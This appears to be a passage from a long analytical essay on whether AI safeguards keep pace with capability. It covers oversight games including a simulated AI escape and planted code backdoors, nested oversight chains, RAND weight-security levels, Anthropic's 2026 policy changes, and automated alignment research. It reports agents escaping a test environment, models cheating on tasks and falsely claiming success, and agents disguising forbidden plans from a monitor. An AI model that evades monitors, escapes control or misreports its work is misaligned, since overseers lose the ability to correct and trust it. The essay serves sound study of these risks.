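With equal ratings, the Guard wins 50% of games. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins about 9%. With an 800-point lead for the Houdini, the Guard wins about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at a single game. As a rough measure of a model's general ability, Engels and colleagues use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected the two ratings to be related in three stages. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above it, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed amount, called the slope, to the game rating. Eventually more ability stops helping, as it does for a perfect player of noughts and crosses. They first tested this on a simple counting game, and the results roughly showed all three stages.

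The slopes matter most for the dispute about safeguards, because progress helps oversight if overseers gain more than attackers from each point of general ability. The table shows the direction of the slopes for each game and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the attacker's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
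|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has planted in a program | Attackers improve faster; overseers barely improve | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, attackers stay nearly level | 9.4% |

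The success rates already assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, which the next part explains. They resemble the formula's 9% only by coincidence, because the formula uses the gap in game ratings and the table uses the gap in general ability. Debate has by far the highest rate, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than chance, since a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

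Overseers began Backdoor Code with a large advantage, and even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers did better because more of their planted faults worked, though the ones that worked were no harder to spot. In Debate, Engels and colleagues found similar slopes on two other question sets, but on a third, neither side improved much with general ability.

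Other research gives debate limited support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments in which human and AI judges did better when two models argued against each other than when one model argued alone and was wrong half the time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weak judges could supervise stronger models in some settings but failed when the gap between them grew too large.

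In three of the four games, the overseer's rating rises faster than the attacker's. If the fitted lines hold, oversight would get easier with each generation for a developer who kept the gap between overseer and overseen constant. This is the study's best evidence for the forecast that safeguards will improve along with capability. Backdoor Code, the game closest to work that companies already give to AI, is evidence against it. The forecast also depends on the overseers improving. People's abilities hardly change between model generations, so if people are the overseers, the gap widens and the estimated success rate of oversight generally falls.

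### Chains of overseers

Developers might therefore use AI systems as overseers, in stages. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, people treat the stronger model as trusted and let it oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and work out when it helps.

Every link has to succeed, so they multiply the chances at each link to get the chance for the whole chain. Adding links makes each contest more even but also gives the overseer more contests to win. For example, in a game where one point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings, the target might be 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. A single contest gives the overseer about a 15% chance. With an intermediate model halfway between them in general ability, the attacker is only 50 points ahead at each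 link, so the overseer wins each contest about 43% of the time and both about 18% of the time. Adding a third link lowers the chance of winning them all to about 16%.

The gain is much larger in games that favour the overseer. Suppose an overseer would lead an equally capable attacker by 800 points, and the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Their game ratings are then equal, so the overseer would win a single contest half the time, but a chain of five links succeeds about 88% of the time. In the best cases that Engels and colleagues calculate, a chain raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

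Chains of overseers help only if checking is easier than deceiving at equal ability. Otherwise each extra link adds a contest that the overseer will probably lose, and a single step is best. Complexity theory gives some reason to expect checking to be easier for problems with answers that people can test in pieces. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links grew with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, two links were best over a middle range of gaps and one was best beyond it. Even with the best chain, success became very unlikely in all four games at a gap of about 1,000 points.

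Engels and colleagues calculated results for these chains but didn't run any. Each game tested a single link, and the links of a real chain may affect one another. If an overseer wrongly trusts a model, for example, that model becomes the next overseer and may let others through on purpose. The calculation partly allows for this by counting the whole chain as failed if any link fails, but it assumes a win at one link doesn't change the odds at the next. If every generation shares the same weakness, the links may fail together, and the calculated rates could be off in either direction.

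*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves another limit, which applies when a second judge checks the first and a third checks the second. If each judge sees only the text that the one below passes on, later judges have no more information than earlier ones, so adding judges can't reveal a falsehood that the original text conceals. The chains that Engels and colleagues study are different, because each overseer examines a new system directly. But the result suggests that a chain needs overseers with access to more than the overseen model's words, such as its internal workings or tools for testing its claims.

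*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* objects more generally that if people need one AI to supervise another, they need a third to supervise the supervisor, and so on without ever reaching a guarantee. The first version of the containment paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), made a similar argument about using one AI to guarantee that another carries no catastrophic risk. Both arguments are strong against anyone who promises certainty. But a developer who claims only a low probability of failure can start the chain with people and calculate the probability from there, so the issue becomes how low it is.

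### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the Compton constant. The name comes from a story, perhaps apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues had put the chance of it igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for a nuclear reactor.

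If the four games modeled reality accurately, the constant at a 400-point gap would range from 48% in Debate to 91% in Wargames. Even the lower figure is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. Engels and colleagues don't claim that these are the odds for a real superintelligence. They propose that others measure slopes for the oversight techniques developers actually plan to use and repeat the calculation. There is currently little other basis for an estimate, since the opinions of prominent researchers range from Yann LeCun's view that the risk is negligible to Geoffrey Hinton's view that loss of control is the default outcome.

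The constant covers a single attempt at oversight, but graduated safety levels repeat the attempt with each new generation of models. If each generation carries an independent 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having it falls below half after seven generations. At 1%, that takes 69 generations. A company that released one generation a year would probably keep control for decades if the risk stayed at 1% as its models grew more capable.

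An overseer can also lose one game without losing control. An overseer who caught only one attempt in ten would still catch at least one of twenty independent attempts about 88% of the time, and the developer could then retrain the model or shut it down. This is a fair defence of oversight for models that people can still defeat, but it fails if the one-attempt problem from the previous section is real, because a single undetected success would then be enough to lose control. Engels and colleagues make a similar point about Backdoor Code, where a failure rate below 1% might be disastrous if the program mattered to national security.

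### From the 2025 games to superintelligence

These games are far removed from overseeing a real superintelligence. The models ranged from a small version of Llama 3.2 to a 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, and their general ratings spanned about 270 points. The 400-point results therefore come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side reaches the point where more ability stops helping. If overseers reached that point first, the estimates would be too optimistic. In a well-designed game, attackers might reach it first, and oversight could then work against systems far more capable than the overseer.

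Nobody knows how many points ahead a superintelligence would be, and the question may have no answer. Chatbot Arena records which answers people prefer, so its scores mean little once voters can't tell which of two answers is better. A gap of 400 points is also small, only about 1.5 times the range among models that people were using in 2025.

The games are also simplified in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The planted faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to human reviewers, and simulating an escape is different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters in Debate opposed each other, although capable ones might cooperate to mislead the judge. They also told the models to deceive instead of training them to, which may understate what a truly hostile system could do. All the models are now well behind the frontier, and the fall in monitorability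 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggests that overseers of newer systems may have less evidence to work with.

Research from 2026 tests parts of this picture without repeating the whole experiment. *The Oversight Gap* most strongly challenges the idea that more capable models make better overseers. It tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a perfect checker would always get right. They scored not far above chance, falling short of perfect by 30 to 49 points, with an average of 39. The shortfall showed no link to general capability, though a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link. A 20-line program did the same check perfectly. When researchers told the models what to compare, the average score for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

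This is encouraging for oversight of known dangers, since a clear instruction may help more than a stronger monitor. It is less encouraging for superintelligence, because whoever writes the instruction must already know what to look for. The finding also makes the rising lines for Guards in the 2025 games harder to interpret, because an overseer's skill may depend as much on how people set up its task as on its general ability. Extending a line fitted to one setup could therefore overestimate or underestimate that skill.

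*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Developers and outside groups have begun applying control techniques to AI agents. These techniques should work even if a model is working against them, but nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case based on them, and they provide no way to tell when the risks from automated AI research have become excessive.

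## Anthropic's 2026 policy and the highest level of security

Besides oversight, a developer could offer security as a safeguard at the highest threshold, and researchers have tried to set out what the top level of security would require. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It explained that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, and it gave the highest level of security as its example.

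### Five levels of security for model weights

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on preventing theft by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) judged that undoing that training would almost certainly cost less than 1% of what it cost to train the model.

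The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack AI model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo and colleagues estimated which attackers could carry out each attack, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a stronger attacker than the last.

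| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at the fifth level as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. An SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" them, which is much weaker than a guarantee. Among other things, the developer has to keep the weights on a completely isolated network and strictly limit connections to it. Companies have worked very differently. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes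 still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and that this would probably become rarer.

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Two years later, the work still consists largely of writing requirements. Thiergart and colleagues published the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. According to an unofficial copy updated that June, the standard contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan, so a developer that wants SL5 in 2029 has to make some decisions now.

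In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach that level and warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If criminals can soon do what only state agencies can do today, a developer will need a higher security level just to keep the same model as safe as before.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five security levels to research ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass on an idea, even though a thief can't copy it as a single file. A company could therefore lose its lead even if its weights stay secure.

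### When the model is the attacker

All five levels rank human attackers and the institutions behind them. Some of the measures would also hinder a model that acted against its developer. An isolated network, for example, blocks the way out as well as the way in. But unlike a thief, a model does not have to break in, because developers run it on their own machines. They also let it write code there, and some of that code may be part of the security system.

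A hostile model might do harm without leaving the company's systems. In the change log of its 2025 policy, Anthropic explained that the main danger from models able to automate an entry-level researcher's work was sabotage inside the company, which generally did not depend on theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes sabotage a separate threshold, out of concern that a model could manipulate the training of its successor or the evidence people use to judge whether that successor is safe. The suggested measures are restricting what models can access, reviewing their code, monitoring them, and gathering evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. Most of these are oversight and alignment measures, so a developer that relied on the RAND levels alone would miss the problem.

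SL5 falls further short for superintelligence. It is measured against the best human institutions, and a superintelligence would by definition far exceed them at everything, including hacking. Reaching SL5 would therefore be little evidence that a developer could contain one. SL5 would still be necessary, because a state could steal a well-behaved superintelligence and retrain it for its own purposes.

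In 2023 Anthropic could assume that even simple security measures would probably stop a model at its next safety level from stealing its own weights. Since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, that assumption has looked much less reliable for the strongest models.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic loosely modelled its policy's own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. These levels cover misuse as well as theft, and their numbers do not correspond to RAND's. The 2023 policy was the first of its kind from a major developer. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training, or delay release, whenever its ability to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, calls this promise perhaps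 the most notable part of the policy.

The rules for the pause were fairly exact. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing (computing adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective computing at which a model would become dangerous. If a test triggered and the next level's protections were ready, training could continue. If they were not, Anthropic would stop and investigate. It could resume if the test had been too cautious, but otherwise had to define the next level and put its protections against theft and escape in place. If a model was already dangerous, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

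Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Ordinary competition did not count. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out relaxing a safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

The policy's stated aim, though, was to enable the safe use of stronger models, and it was never a ban. Anthropic guessed that an ASL-4 model would surpass the best people in some dangerous fields but not in all, which puts superintelligence at ASL-5 or above. The policy left those levels open, with only an ellipsis for them in its table.

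Anthropic had promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it built models that reached the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct groups. Two months later, it applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still left most of the ASL-4 protections undefined.

That version kept the pause but made it more flexible. If ASL-3 protections were late, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If none were available, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would not train an equally capable or stronger model until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

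### What version 3.0 says instead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for every developer. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |
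| Helping expert teams to make novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on the likeliest threats | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
| Chances for a model to commit serious sabotage | Publish what the models can and tend to do, and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that lastingly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
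| Automating the work of large, top-level research teams | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment checks, outside review | A strong argument covering top-tier states, the company's own staff and the models, probably with security near SL4 |

Under the recommendations, developers would make a convincing argument, close to a safety case, rather than follow a fixed list of protections, which Anthropic had come to find too rigid. Anthropic thinks that an outside body should decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether they are good enough, and that national regulators should agree on standards of evidence.

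Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated research, and only in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

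These conditions do not cover the case in which a careless competitor is close behind, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. One such competitor releases Anthropic from both promises, and so does a lack of good evidence about rivals. Anthropic expects that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation applies.

Some readers took the policy to mean that the company would no longer pause in any other case. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and described this as a change of wording rather than substance. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases too. This statement of intent is probably sincere, but it leaves the decision to the company at the time, whereas the 2023 policy was meant to settle it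 in advance.

In place of the old requirement, Anthropic has to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. If the overall risk from AI is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly by pointing to its rivals, it has to explain that reasoning in the report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, then have to approve the report. Anthropic previously refused to excuse its own risk by comparing itself with competitors, but it now has a procedure for doing so.

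### Where the new scale ends

The highest threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy concerns automated research, and there is none for superintelligence. Anthropic treats the automated research threshold as the point after which other dangers could develop very quickly. In February 2026, the company set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

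Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective computing normally grew ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. A steady overall pace would not meet this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

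The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at this threshold and never mentions SL5. This is odd, because a developer is supposed to show that even groups backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, and SL5 is meant to stop such groups. Anthropic partly answers this by tying the requirement to the strongest attackers outside any credible safety agreement. If the leading states had joined one, their agencies would no longer count as threats and SL4 might be enough. Without an agreement, SL4 looks too low for these attackers.

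Anthropic (2026) does mention SL5 in a post explaining the rewrite. It quotes the RAND finding that SL5 is not currently possible, to show that a company might be unable to meet the requirements of its own highest levels. Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

That explanation matters to the dispute over a terminal halt, because if Anthropic had kept its pledge and set the top level at SL5, it would have had to stop there until governments helped it or the technology improved. Graduated levels with honest requirements would then have become a halt for at least one company, which changed the levels before that could happen.

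### Whether a careful developer should stop alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened by February 2026 but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

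The post gives two more reasons. The first is that the test results were ambiguous, whereas the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. The second reason is that political opinion had turned against regulation.

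The argument for staying in the race can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose two careless developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 1% chance. If the chances are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 10.7%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to about 9.8%. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it makes the other two more dangerous. To justify staying, the careful developer's research, example and lobbying would have to cut each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.5%. That isn't a large effect and may be real, but nobody has measured it. Staying also adds risk, because a strong competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

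The best evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to such frameworks. Anthropic cites this influence as a success. But if others copied the stronger 2023 policy, they may also copy the weaker 2026 one.

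An obvious objection is that a safeguard requirement does not bind a developer if it gives way to competition. Competition makes safeguards a disadvantage, so a rule that lapses under pressure from rivals lapses when it is most needed. Any developer can also regard itself as the careful one. If each of them reasons as Anthropic does, they all continue, including companies that would gladly stop if the others did. Anthropic made much the same point in a 2023 footnote, and it has not explained why that point was wrong, only why it became hard to act on.

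Anthropic also reports that the old approach worked where it applied. It says that treating ASL-3 protections as a condition of release led it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, at a reasonable cost. The company hopes that public goals will exert similar pressure, and by April 2026 it had already launched the ambitious security projects on its roadmap. But launching a project is much easier than delaying a profitable model because the project has not succeeded.

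Still, the objection does not show that Anthropic should have kept the pledge. A promise that everyone expects a company to abandon protects nobody, and abandoning it openly, before it came into force at the higher levels, is better than quietly redefining those levels. One company can pause briefly, as OpenAI did in 2026, but a pause until SL5 was available could take years, and few companies would still have any influence over the technology afterwards. The bigger weakness of version 3.0 is its conditions. Anthropic could have promised to stop if its main rivals made the same promise, with outside inspectors to check. Instead, it committed to matching rivals that already have strong protections, which gives companies that all have weak protections no way to strengthen them together.

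This episode mostly supports the claim about competition, one of the four behind the case for a halt. Anthropic had promised to wait for adequate safeguards, but before any wait began, it decided that it could not make that promise alone. The state of SL5 also supports the claim that adequate safeguards do not exist yet, at least against the strongest states. It does not support the claim that they never could, since the researchers working on SL5 expect to reach it with enough time, money and government help. It also leaves open whether anyone could prove a safeguard adequate for a superintelligence, although Anthropic's warning that capable models might tamper with the evidence makes such a proof less plausible.

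Anthropic's recommendations could serve as a draft of the common rules that the competition claim calls for. If a regulator adopted them and had the power to stop developers whose arguments it found inadequate, no developer could lawfully pass the top threshold without first making an argument the regulator accepted. This would in effect be a conditional prohibition, and the regulator would have to decide what counts as a strong argument about a system more capable than the people judging it.

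## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and the case that safeguards will keep pace

A regulator in that position would need help, and opponents of a terminal halt expect much of it to come from AI. Their main argument is that AI systems that get better at research also get better at safety research, so each generation can help make the next one safe. If they are right, developers only have to align the next model well enough to trust its research, and nobody has to know today how to align a superintelligence.

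### From Superalignment to automated researchers

OpenAI turned this idea into a plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that existing alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, and that people won't be able to reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. They therefore proposed to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of four years.

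The plan depended on trusting the first automated researcher. The team meant to use AI to help people judge difficult work and to search the model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal processes. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left, but the idea persisted. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". By his account, Anthropic's model Claude took over writing almost all research code and reading most transcripts during 2025.

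The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He focuses on what he calls an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do everything the best human alignment researchers do. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP first and use it to finish much faster. An alignment MVP might even let people succeed where they would fail alone.

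This shows that using AI researchers is at least as promising as relying on people alone, but not that either approach works. Carlsmith accepts that both might fail, and lists never building superintelligence as one response. Someone who thinks no adequate safeguard could exist can therefore accept his reasoning and still want a permanent ban.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic has the most direct evidence that AI can do some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced several kinds of misbehaviour in language models with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The largest test came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix (*Automated Researchers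 Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and submitted its code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. If the code passed, the researcher trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The researchers shared their findings and could build on each other's code.

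Three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measured each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half its gap. They combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The first version of the study, which had the more sweeping title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the following results for the best method in each case.

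| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
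| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to improve these benchmark scores, so Chen and colleagues also tested the methods elsewhere. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better on almost every test with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the response.

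The improvements came with weaker instruction-following, which the pass mark partly hid. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. But in their detailed results, instruction-following fell for all ten failures, by roughly 10 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. The samples were too small for the check to detect drops of that size, so it could rule out only much larger ones. In the revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues accordingly say that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

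A smaller experiment came closer to the situation the argument for AI-assisted safety describes. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

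The result is impressive for the effort involved, and it is the first step in the chain that Leike and Sutskever described. But the weaker model scored almost as high as the stronger one, 156 against 158, on an index that combines many capability tests. The 65% is also a score on the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet was optimising for, whereas the main experiment used Petri as an independent test.

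### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of two and a half, and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored these ideas in the same way.

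The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues say that they do not treat this as a direct comparison, chiefly because the agents could test an idea, read the score and try again, and the people could not. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so some of its advantage is luck. The scoring rule probably widened the gap, because an untested idea that missed one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

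In the deception results, the size of the automated researchers' advantage depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20%. But the automated figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all the human ideas. According to Anthropic, the best automated method is only 20% better than the best human one.

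In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups performed about equally well. They suggest that current automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced people. The result supports this for choosing a starting point, but both groups first read research published by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used a single published technique. In a separate run without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from about 29% to 21%, though one run is weak evidence.

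The study supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion, a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, AI agents search for methods at a scale no human team could match, and people refine what the agents find. The case against a halt also requires people to keep doing their part when the research concerns systems they cannot understand.

### Checking research that people could not have done

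A benchmark lets someone check a result without understanding how the researcher got it. Much of alignment research has no such test, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). Their concern applies even if no AI system is deliberately sabotaging the research.

At each step, they explain, researchers have to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues hidden goals. They can't measure this directly by releasing the model where it could do serious harm, so they collect indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on smaller models. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the new model from each result. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong, and experts disagree.

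Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI research would be harder for people to catch than errors in human research. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Some would be mistakes no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. AI also produces more research than people can read carefully, and a method for aligning a superintelligence might rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

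Current models overstate what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims success on 29%. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, they only know about the cheating they caught. They caught it mostly because the agents wrote down their intentions, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

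Carlsmith answers that the early automated researchers only have to match the best people, and scientists already judge work of that standard. Besides reading the work, scientists can study how the AI system behaves on problems with known answers to decide how far to trust it on others. Weaker systems can also help with the checking, as in the chains of overseers described earlier. He is most optimistic about experimental alignment research, because the next experiment tends to expose a false claim. Once AI can do that work, it can run thousands of experiments on the checking methods.

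He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about the answer. This includes some alignment research and, he accepts, at least part of the work of putting together a safety case. The work people rely on to decide whether to build the next model is therefore among the hardest to check.

Both sides propose similar experiments. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, so that researchers can measure how much each checking method helps. If non-experts with AI assistance did nearly as well as experts, the objection would be much weaker. It would still apply to questions on which there are no experts, which may include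 how a superintelligence behaves.

### Known failures and unknown ones

The automated researchers fixed failures that people had already identified and built benchmarks for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so their agents would have nothing to optimise. A failure that is minor in today's models could be dangerous in later ones.

Their hidden benchmarks show that a fix can extend to new examples of the same problem. For power seeking, the hidden test consisted of unfamiliar games from a collection that the agents had already used. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but it does not show whether a fix would work on a different failure. Methods tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests of the same problem, which suggests that a fix generalises more widely when it is developed on more varied tests. Fixing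 one failure can also make another worse, which is why the experiment on Opus 4.8 addressed all ten failures together.

Defenders reply that researchers can look for failures before they arise naturally. One approach is to build "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave so that they can study them, as biologists study fruit flies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who values them because researchers can use them to test and improve their methods. Chen and colleagues suggest using past generations of AI models to train a model that predicts each generation's failures from what researchers knew about the one before.

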